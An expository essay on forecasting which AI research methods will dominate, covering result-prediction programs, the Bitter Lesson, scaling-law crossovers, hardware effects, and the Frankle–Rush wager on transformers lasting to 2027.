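A program that is moderately accurate at comparing two methods can still often miss the best of many. Suppose 16 methods enter a knockout contest and a program picks the winner of each match. The best method wins only if the program judges it correctly four times in a row. At 77% accuracy, this happens 35% of the time (0.77⁴). At 64%, it happens 17% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Either program would greatly help a laboratory that can run only a few experiments, but even the more accurate one would miss the best method about two times in three.

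The calculation is also optimistic, because strong rivals tend to be close, and close pairs are harder to predict. The fine-tuned model of Mule and colleagues was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others.

Bansal and colleagues measure the value of a prediction another way, using R², the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results explain. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, a model's top-ranked idea improves on the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, on average. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its top choice should achieve about 70% of the best possible gain. However, all five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted an improvement of only 1.2 standard deviations. A method that comes to dominate a field is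 often an unusually large improvement, and these models are worst at judging the size of such improvements.

Knowledge from one setting also carries over only partly to others. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings and asked Claude Opus 5 to rank new changes by how much they would help. They scored its rankings by their correlation with the real order, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Giving the model records of past experiments in the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five settings that involved pretraining small language models, giving it records from the other four settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

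In one example, variants of Muon, a procedure for updating a model's weights, had mostly helped in other settings. A simple program that looks for similar past experiments therefore predicted that one variant would improve a small model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Past success can mislead because how much a method helps depends on what it is combined with, and nearly all of that may change over ten years.

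These programs also need a written description of each idea and a benchmark for comparing them, so they are no better than a fitted curve at accounting for a method that nobody has proposed. A benchmark score leaves out much of what helps a method spread, including its cost and how well it suits the available chips.

### Leakage and influence

A program may seem to predict well because it has already seen the answers, a problem known as leakage. Wen and colleagues guarded against it by requiring at least one idea in every test pair to date from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and by blocking later papers from their program's searches. Mule and colleagues split most of their ideas within each period between training and testing, so their model could learn from ideas as recent as those in the test, or more recent, which a real forecaster cannot do. The model did much worse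 on their 705 pairs from other subjects, which came from papers dated 2024 or later, though the change of subject may also explain the drop.

Science4Cast has a subtler form of leakage. Krenn and colleagues drew their list of concepts from all papers up to 2020. A program meant to use only research up to 2017 therefore received the names of some concepts that had not yet appeared in any paper.

Li and colleagues tested for leakage by comparing periods that GPT-4.1 might have read about in training with later ones. At least one idea came true in 74% of the earlier episodes and 73% of the later ones, but the periods also differed in how many papers they contained, so the comparison is weak evidence about leakage. They recommend a better method, storing the forecasts before the papers exist.

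Published forecasts can also change what researchers do. In *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, Krenn says the goal is to build a source of inspiration for scientists, "almost like an artificial muse". If many scientists followed the program's suggestions, the predicted links would appear partly because the program had predicted them, and its measured accuracy would rise even if the program had not improved.

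Wang and colleagues used their predictions to choose which experiments to run. When they had records from the same setting, the best improvement they found was 16% larger for the same number of experiments. But choosing experiments this way can keep a good idea from being tested, and because rejected ideas produce no results, nobody learns which rejections were mistakes. A laboratory could check by testing a few low-ranked ideas chosen at random.

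## The bitter lesson: betting on methods that use more computing power

A program that predicts experimental results needs thousands of past cases to learn from. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a much simpler rule: general methods that keep improving with more computing power, or compute, win in the long run. He published the essay in March, the same month that Eger's team published its forecast.

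Sutton's argument starts from the falling price of computing. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to treat their computing power as fixed. Almost the only way to improve a program is then to add human knowledge, which helps at first. But computers soon become much faster, and the added knowledge often makes the program too complicated to take advantage of them. A simpler method that can use the extra power then overtakes it. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers like to build their own understanding into programs, and those programs keep losing to ones built without it.

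### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supports the rule with four cases. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves and replies. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and some complained that "brute force" was not how people played.

Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search because Go has far more possible moves than chess, but the successful programs combined search with learning. By playing against itself, a program learned to estimate which side was winning from any position, so it did not have to follow each line of play to the end.

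In the 1970s, DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition contest. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others won with hidden Markov models, statistical systems that learn from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. Deep learning later replaced these models, using even less built-in human knowledge and even more computation. In vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for hand-chosen features such as edges and cylinders. Neural networks later learned better features from images.

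Sutton concludes that two methods, search and learning, seem to improve without limit as compute grows. He argues that developers should build AI systems that can make discoveries, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

### A rule that removes candidates

This was a real prediction in 2019, because before the 2020s, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers looked to new architectures for progress and few thought scale alone would be enough. Large language models have since taken over much of the work of specialised language systems, as someone following the rule would have expected. Sutton, however, later doubted that they were a good example of it.

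But the rule doesn't help predict which method will win when all the candidates learn from data. Hidden Markov models beat hand-built speech systems and then lost to neural networks, and both results fit the lesson. Recurrent networks and GANs also learned from data and improved with more compute, yet transformers and diffusion models replaced them. By 2019, most methods presented at machine learning conferences would have met Sutton's criterion.

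The rule is therefore better for eliminating methods than for predicting which one will dominate. It could have helped a reader of Hao's article, published two months earlier, dismiss a return to hand-written rules, but not choose between deep learning and some other way of learning from data.

Sutton's rule also sets no deadline. He writes of what works "ultimately" and "in the long run", so a supporter can always say that a losing method needs more time. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) discusses a similar problem with the claim that AI improves with compute. The weak version, that error falls along a particular curve, can be tested, but the strong version, that new abilities will emerge unexpectedly, can't, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. Sutton's rule becomes testable once someone measures how fast each method improves.

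### When a steeper curve overtakes

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. For language models, the usual form is

loss = E + A × C^(−γ)

where C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent γ sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls. In a 2020 law from OpenAI, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, as Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* explains. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.05, because 10^(−0.05) is 0.89.

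Suppose a challenger's error is 5% higher than the leader's today, but its exponent is larger by 0.01. Leave out E and count compute in multiples of today's amount. The challenger catches up when

C^0.01 = 1.05, so C = 1.05^100 ≈ 130

It needs about 130 times more compute. If the exponents differ by only 0.005, it needs 1.05^200, or about 17,000 times more.

The table converts these multiples into years at two growth rates. The faster rate is about 4.1-fold a year, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites as an estimate of the growth in training compute for notable models. The slower rate is a doubling every two years, the traditional pace of Moore's law.

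| Challenger's error today | Advantage in exponent | Extra compute to catch up | Years at 4.1× a year | Years at Moore's law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% higher | 0.015 | 26× | 2.3 | 9 |
| 5% higher | 0.010 | 130× | 3.5 | 14 |
| 5% higher | 0.005 | 17,000× | 6.9 | 28 |
| 10% higher | 0.010 | 14,000× | 6.8 | 28 |

A forecaster who measures an advantage of 0.01, give or take 0.005, can't tell whether the challenger will need 26 times more compute to catch up or 17,000 times more. If the true advantage is zero, the challenger will never catch up. The date also depends on whether companies keep raising their spending. If compute grew only because chips got cheaper, the wait would be about four times as long.

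*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one varied with model size. A later survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), reports that the standard transformer scales best overall, though some alternatives do better at particular sizes.

The placement of normalisation layers in the transformer shows how fragile a predicted crossing can be. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range. The original 2017 design placed them after each main step, and developers later moved them in front. The field took nearly three years to settle on the change. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the answer with little computing power. They trained hundreds of models with 4 million and 34 million parameters (adjustable weights), fitted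 curves to the results, and checked the curves on models with 134 million.

The newer placement scaled better over the sizes tested. Beyond those sizes, the forecast depended on E. The newer design stayed ahead when the team assumed that E was the same for both designs, but the older one eventually overtook it when they estimated E separately for each. Both assumptions predicted the 134-million-parameter results about equally well, so the team could not tell from the data which forecast was right. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise trusting the curves only near the sizes tested. They also consider it a drawback that the older design was harder to tune.

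Tuning means choosing the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Small models are especially sensitive to these choices. Lourie and colleagues could not fit a reliable scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A new method can easily seem to scale badly because nobody has found the right settings for it.

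### The transformer's growing lead

Gundlach and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on which advances gain from scale. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, they could account for less than a factor of 10. Other improvements described in the literature added less than another factor of 10.

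They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. The comparison was with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. These were the fitted exponents:

| Architecture | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer without four later improvements | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

Most of the difference appeared with the switch to the transformer, and later improvements barely changed the slope. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the curves to 2023 compute budgets, about 10²² arithmetic operations, implies that the switch to early transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

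Dividing compute better between model size and training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements brought the total to about 3,360. The switch to transformers and the better division of compute both depend on scale. Together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

The total is very sensitive to the slopes. It falls to 485 if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if the gap is 25% larger. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than the exact factor.

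In these experiments the transformer led at every size, so a small test was enough to show that it was the better method, but not how large its lead would become. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may lose at small sizes and win at large ones, and that researchers with small budgets would probably discard them.

The study that produced the estimate of 22,000 had considered changes in the exponents and found their effect negligible. However, it used data from past models, whose training budgets had risen steadily over time. In such data, one invention whose benefit grows with compute looks much like a steady stream of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures at the same budgets, which separates the two explanations better.

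The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays at a factor of two. A forecaster could extrapolate the growing advantage over LSTMs even if nobody invented anything new.

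*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that it partly reflects what researchers chose to work on. Developers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they were already planning larger training runs. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that help small models instead.

### A disagreement about optimizers

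An optimizer, such as Muon, is a procedure for updating a model's weights. AdamW has been the standard for years, but the developers of many rivals claim that theirs train language models up to twice as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tuned AdamW and ten alternatives and tested them on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

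No rival optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Some earlier claims of larger speedups came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, since changing its learning rate alone could double its speed on a small model. The best rivals' advantage shrank as models grew, from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The team extrapolated this trend and predicted that Muon, one of the strongest rivals, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

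In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a different result by adjusting the training settings for model size, using rules they derived for each optimizer. Muon and two similar optimizers then stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Qiu and colleagues point out that when the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly poor setting can hide the whole benefit of a new optimizer.

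Developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion parameters, including Kimi K2. This counts against the prediction that its advantage would vanish at 7 billion parameters, though a developer's choice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison at that size. Even on the more favourable result, Muon offers a constant saving, which lowers the scaling-law curve without making it steeper.

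Steeper curves seem possible within the transformer family. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) began training with a fairly shallow transformer and copied its middle layers partway through to make it deeper. They reasoned that networks learn simple patterns first and need the extra depth mainly later. They also rescaled the signal between groups of layers and added back an earlier version of the input, which helps deep layers stay useful.

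At 10¹⁸ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the growing one, and at 10²⁰ it needed 1.55 times as much. The team then trained a much larger growing model on a related dataset, using eight times the compute of any model used to fit the curve, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. The estimated advantage at that budget was 1.8 times, and the team projects 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of a modern training run. That is roughly 8,000 times the compute of their largest experiment, so the projection depends heavily on the slopes staying the same.

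Tuning also mattered here. One of the team's designs added only the rescaling and the earlier input, with no growth. Its steeper slope disappeared when the team trained it with settings chosen for a standard transformer.

### Ideas that suit the available chips

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary techniques existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications they require. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team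 did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Software can favour an idea too. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mainly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which made logical rules easy to write but neural networks awkward to build. More recently, capsule networks, a 2017 vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most researchers relied on.

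This weakens the idea that compute is a neutral test of methods. Two methods may need the same number of operations, yet one may run ten times faster on the chips people own. Developing a new chip takes years and tens of millions of dollars, so developers design for methods that are already popular. Hooker expects this to make unusual ideas increasingly expensive to try. Even Deep Blue, Sutton's first example, benefited from chips built specially for chess.

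A supporter of the bitter lesson can reply that neural networks won in the end, so hardware affected when they took over but not whether they would. This reply is only partly convincing, because an idea that never had suitable chips would be missing from the history, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell how such an idea would have done on other hardware.

The transformer partly supports both sides. It processes all the positions in a training text at once, which suits graphics chips, while a recurrent network processes them in order. But Gundlach and colleagues measured computation in arithmetic operations rather than hours, and still found a steeper curve for the transformer. Its fit with existing chips can't directly explain that advantage, though that fit may have attracted the researchers who learned to tune transformers well.

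Forecasters should measure a method's performance against the cost of running it on chips that will be available. If nobody is building hardware for a method, a promising trend in its performance as computing power grows is weaker evidence that it will dominate.

### Slower returns to scale

Hooker's later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), argues that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a commentary on the essay, notes that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

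These comparisons show that a model's size is a poor guide to its quality, but size is only one factor in training compute, which is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. Falcon therefore used only about five times as much compute, although it was more than 22 times as large. Llama-3 was also the newer model, so the result reflects better data and methods. Within the Llama-3 family, the 70B model still beat the 8B model.

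*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) distinguishes small models that do worse only because they have seen too little data from those that could not match a larger model even with unlimited data. The first kind can catch up if trained on more data. Llama-3's win over Falcon shows how much a small model can gain from more data, but it doesn't show that size no longer matters.

Diminishing returns are a stronger part of the objection. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns shrink so much that even companies whose compute budgets grow exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage in capability.

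Diminishing returns do not overturn Sutton's ranking of methods, because a general method can still outperform a hand-built one when both gain less from added computing power. But diminishing returns could slow a method that is behind and catching up, since companies may stop paying for larger training runs once each brings a smaller improvement.

Since 2025, companies seem to have changed how they use compute rather than stopped scaling. According to the news outlet Transformer, they lacked the computing capacity to enlarge pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers. OpenAI could release a better reasoning model by the summer of 2025 with less pretraining, or wait perhaps another year for a larger one. Reasoning models still use a great deal of compute, but much of it goes into reinforcement learning and answering each question. Pretraining has not stalled. In the OpenAI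 figures that Cotra and Denain examined, loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. Better methods may explain part of that change, but it is hard to reconcile with a gradual end to scaling.

Larger models, more data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are all ways of using more computation for learning or search, so no one could have used Sutton's rule to predict which would bring the next gains.

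### Choosing examples after the outcome

Sutton wrote the essay after all four contests had been decided, and he describes the cases as "some of the most prominent". He lists no failed attempts to win through computing power, so readers cannot tell from the essay how often the strategy succeeds.

In the 1980s Japan's government funded one such failure, the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build powerful parallel computers for logic programming. A logic program answers a question by searching through combinations of rules, so the project combined search with a large investment in hardware, but it did not produce the leading approach to AI.

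Most real systems mix general methods with built-in knowledge, which makes it tempting to credit computation when they succeed and blame the built-in knowledge when they fail. A defender of the bitter lesson could say that the project failed because people had to write the rules, but Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge. Its designers worked with chess masters to adjust how it scored positions, and Sutton still counts it as a victory for search. Even the convolutional networks in Sutton's vision example have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same anywhere in the picture.

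The success of large language models after 2019 is better evidence than the four original cases, because Sutton could not have selected it when he wrote the essay. But it is only one success, and many people remember the essay because of it. A fairer test would start with all the serious methods of a given year, record how steeply each improves with compute, and check a decade later whether the one that improved most steeply had become dominant. The projection by Chen and colleagues is already specific enough to check by training both of their designs with 10²⁵ operations and measuring whether the advantage is close to 2.7.

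## The wager on whether transformers would still lead in 2027

Two computer scientists, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have a bet that will be settled on 1 January 2027. When they explained their positions, Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train language models. Rush was a professor at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Hugging Face, a company best known for promoting transformers.

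*Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, reproduces the bet's terms. Frankle wins if on that date "a Transformer-like model will continue to hold" the best results on "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing. Otherwise Rush wins. The copied terms do not define "Transformer-like", and one trader complained that the bet's website gave no details either.

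### The reasons on each side

Rush explained his side to Chris Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022). While writing a talk for students on how transformers had changed in five years, he concluded that nothing important had changed. The advances were in data and training, and code from 2017 still looked much the same. He wondered whether that would hold for another five years. He was also interested in S4, an early state-space model with a very different design, and hoped someone in a laboratory with a fairly small budget could still invent something radically new.

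Even so, he expected to lose. Anyone who trains a very large model has to plan years ahead, secure the computing power and build the software, so few will risk a major change. Chip makers would also design hardware for the transformer, making it harder to replace. This is an example of Hooker's hardware lottery. Rush said the bet was partly about "the sociology of science".

Frankle argued from history, saying in Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity* in May 2023 that recurrent networks had lasted for decades, that convolutional networks were still in use, and that fundamental improvements in architecture are hard to find. According to TubeGraph, which publishes video summaries, he said in a 2024 interview that a good new architecture takes roughly a generation to arrive. He also acknowledged that nobody had scaled up LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, as far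 as transformers. The transformer's success might therefore partly reflect where people put their effort.

Frankle's examples show how long architectures survive, but the bet is about how long one leads. Recurrent networks survived for decades but led language research for only a few years before the transformer arrived. If leaders fall at random at a constant rate and last 20 years on average, the transformer had an 81% chance in October 2022 of still leading at the deadline. If they last ten years on average, it had a 65% chance. Both figures favour Frankle but leave him a sizeable chance of losing.

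### What attention costs

Rivals such as S4 attracted interest because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length of the text. For each token, a language model compares a query with the keys of all the tokens so far. The tenth token needs ten comparisons and the ten-thousandth needs ten thousand, so a text of n tokens needs

1 + 2 + … + n ≈ n² ÷ 2

comparisons each time the model applies attention. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. A text 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

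In short texts this hardly matters, because the rest of the network does most of the work. Let d be the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 24d² operations. Attention to n earlier tokens adds about 4nd operations, half of them to compare the query with the keys and half to average the information at those positions. The two costs are equal when

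4nd = 24d², so n = 6d

In a model with a width of 4,096, attention takes more computation than the rest of the model once the context reaches about 25,000 tokens. Most models in 2022 could process only a few thousand tokens, so attention was a small part of their computation. It is a much larger part for an agent that processes a whole codebase.

Memory is often the tighter limit. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a key and a value (the information to be averaged) for every token in every layer. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, that takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. For a single user, a text of 100,000 tokens fills 52 gigabytes, most of the memory of a large graphics chip. Developers reduce this several-fold by sharing or compressing the keys and values, but the total still grows with every token.

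### What a fixed-size memory loses

A state-space model replaces the growing store with a state, a list of numbers whose length never changes. At each token it computes

new state = A × old state + B × token

output = C × new state

where A, B and C are tables of numbers that come from training. The hundred-thousandth token costs no more than the tenth. In S4 the tables are the same for every token, which allows a chip to process an entire training text in parallel. A later design, Mamba, adjusts the update to each token, so the model can keep a name and discard a filler word.

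Linear attention reaches a similar result from the other direction. Ordinary attention passes each match between a query q and a key k through an exponential function, so the model has to compute every pair separately. Without the exponential, and leaving out a scaling step, the output is a sum of terms (q · k) × v, where v is the value stored with each key. The query is the same in every term, so the model can take it outside the sum:

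output = q × (k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ)

The part in brackets is a table of fixed size. The model adds one product to it for each token and never has to reread earlier tokens.

Models with a fixed-size state are worse at exact recall. If every key has length one, looking up a key in the model's table returns the value stored with it plus a fraction of every other stored value. That fraction is zero only if the other key is at right angles to the one being looked up. With keys of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to each other, so the table can hold only 128 items before the values start to mix. Newer versions erase an old entry before writing a new one, which reduces the mixing but doesn't raise the limit. A real model has many such tables, so it can hold far more than 128 items, but its capacity is still fixed. A model with full attention can go back to page 3 of a long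 contract and copy a serial number, whereas a model with a fixed state can do so only if it kept the number when it first read it.

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay from March 2026, cites recent proofs that the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that better engineering cannot remove. Such proofs about attention's running time depend on an unproved conjecture about the difficulty of certain search problems. They also support the case for keeping transformers, because if no method can do everything attention does in much less than quadratic time, a much faster architecture must lack some of attention's abilities.

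### Many proposals and few replacements

Designs that needed less compute than transformers had been appearing for years before the bet. *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (Lei, 2021) introduced SRU++, which combines attention with a fast recurrent network. It predicted text better than leading transformers on standard benchmarks, using between a third and a tenth of the training compute. The bet's measure was the best benchmark results, and a mixed design was already ahead on at least one test in 2021, but developers of large language models did not adopt it.

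Results like this often failed to carry over to other settings. In 2021, researchers at Google retested many published changes to the transformer under the same conditions, across the common uses of language models. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did were mainly small changes or ones developed in the same code that the team used for its tests. With convolutional networks, by contrast, developers replaced one component after another over the years and kept the improvements.

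The finding supports Frankle's side, but it has two possible explanations. The original transformer may have been close to the best design of its kind, or researchers may have tuned their proposals to conditions specific to their own laboratories. Either way, a forecaster in 2022 had good reason to discount a new architecture's first impressive result. By mid-2023 researchers had proposed dozens of more efficient forms of attention, and none had replaced the standard form outside a few niches.

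### Open models split over hybrids

The designs that finally spread were hybrids, which use linear attention or state-space layers for most of their depth and keep a few layers of full attention for exact recall. If only one layer in four uses full attention, the store of keys and values shrinks by three quarters, from 52 gigabytes to 13 in the example above.

Developers of open models publish their designs, and these now vary a good deal. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, was comparing the attention mechanisms and other features of 102 models by September 2026. Several well-known ones show the range:

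| Model | Released | Layers that pass information between tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Full attention throughout |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full attention throughout |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 23 state-space layers and 6 full-attention layers |
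| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer |

MiniMax, a Chinese company, is the most instructive case because it returned to full attention after building a hybrid that used linear attention. Its engineers explained that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale it was worse at problems that require several linked steps of reasoning, which those benchmarks had not tested well. The savings were also smaller in practice than in theory, because software for full attention was mature, while linear attention still lacked good support for common ways of saving time and memory, such as reusing work when many requests begin with the same text.

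In the same month Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a hybrid called Kimi Linear and a full-attention model in the same way, and reported that the hybrid did better and generated very long texts up to six times as fast. But Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, and Moonshot had used full attention for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. MiniMax's experience suggests that a hybrid's weaknesses may appear only at the larger scale. Alibaba's use of a hybrid for Qwen3.5, whose largest open version at release has 397 billion parameters, is therefore stronger evidence that the design can work in a large general-purpose model.

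### Whether a hybrid counts as a transformer

If a hybrid holds the best results on 1 January, the outcome of the bet depends on what "Transformer-like" means. In the Latent Space interview, Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla suggested that much would depend on what counts as attention if developers replaced the comparison of queries and keys with something similar. Frankle joked that even a plain network of fully connected layers is a transformer with very simple attention, so Rush had "better be very generous".

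Rush was unsure about the boundary too. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which can contain attention layers, Rush said he would have to discuss it with Frankle. A trader on Manifold later reported that, according to Rush, mixture-of-experts models count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, but only a fellow trader replied, who thought it would count.

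Other markets have tried to define a transformer in advance, and their definitions differ. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, about the first artificial general intelligence, counts a model as a transformer if it passes information between tokens mainly through attention layers. Linear attention counts, so Qwen3.5 would qualify. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 23 state-space layers and 6 attention layers, apparently would not. But its state-space layers are Mamba-2 layers, which are mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention. On that reading Nemotron would qualify too, and Frankle could win the bet because of a descendant of S4, the model that inspired Rush to make it.

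The Manifold market *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has a different safeguard. It resolves to yes if the comparison is too close to call, because no rival has clearly surpassed the transformer. Traders still had to ask whether Mamba counted as a transformer.

The wager is also hard to judge because the strongest models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how their best models work. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* describes the transformer as underpinning virtually every modern large language model. That is the common view and probably broadly correct, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular closed model uses full attention in every layer or in one layer out of four. Unless a company announces that it has dropped attention entirely, Frankle is likely to win by default.

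### Why two forecasts of the same bet differ

The forecasting site Metaculus turned the bet into a public question. Two of the site's users, will_aldred and elifland, wrote it, and it opened in May 2024. Metaculus combines the probabilities that individual forecasters submit, whereas on Manifold the probability is a price that moves as people buy and sell. Saved copies of the two pages give these readings:

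| Date | Site | Chance that transformers still lead | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| February and September 2025 | Metaculus | 90% | 16 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

The probability that the transformer will keep its lead should rise as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for something to replace it. In October 2024 forecasters put that probability at 72%, which implies about a 14% chance of replacement each year. At that rate, their forecast would have reached about 85% by November 2025. They gave 98%, which implies a chance of only 2% a year, so their confidence in the transformer had grown far more than the shorter time left would explain.

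Manifold's traders moved the other way. They gave transformers a 56% chance in August 2025, which the passing of time alone would have raised to about 74% by April 2026, but the price reached only 64%. Taken literally, that price implied more than a one-in-three chance that a challenger would take over most language benchmarks within nine months. This is hard to believe as a forecast about technology, because no rival design without attention was close to the lead.

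Timing does not explain the gap between the sites, since they were 34 percentage points apart in August and September 2025. The wording does not explain it either, because Manifold's "Transformer-like model" is if anything broader than Metaculus's "transformer models" and should have led to the higher forecast.

Doubt about the definition could explain most of it. Suppose two forecasters agree that the leading model has a 50% chance of using full attention throughout, a 45% chance of being a hybrid and a 5% chance of being something else. If one is sure that hybrids count as transformers, that forecaster will give 95%. If the other thinks there is only a 30% chance that hybrids will count, that forecaster will give 50% + 0.3 × 45%, or about 64%.

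The way Manifold works probably matters too. A trader who was sure of a yes could have bought at 64% in April and made a 56% profit by January, but the profit would have been in play money, and the stake would have been tied up for months. Trades in the whole market totaled about 25,000 units of that money, and a newcomer could get 1,000 to start with, so a few stubborn traders could hold the price down.

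The Metaculus figure also has weaknesses. It came from only 19 people, so a few new forecasters could shift it. In 2025 the question page's summary of the evidence still named PaLM and Megatron-Turing NLG as the leading models, although both date from 2022 or earlier. It also cited Eagle 7B, a small recurrent model, as a sign of possible competition. The forecasters may well have been right, but the page gives little evidence that they researched the question carefully.

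The most useful comment on either site may be from a Manifold trader who had bet against the transformer and then sold. The trader now expected researchers to mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Rush gave a similar reason for expecting to lose. The transformer could keep its lead for this reason even if a better design is possible.

### The search for a successor in 2026

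The search for a better architecture continued, however. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling students that he expects another architecture to improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. The essay also gives an economic reason to look for one, which is that when most of the money goes on answering questions, generating text more cheaply is worth more than only training faster. OpenAI spent $2.3 billion on running its models in 2024, 15 times what it spent on training GPT-4.5.

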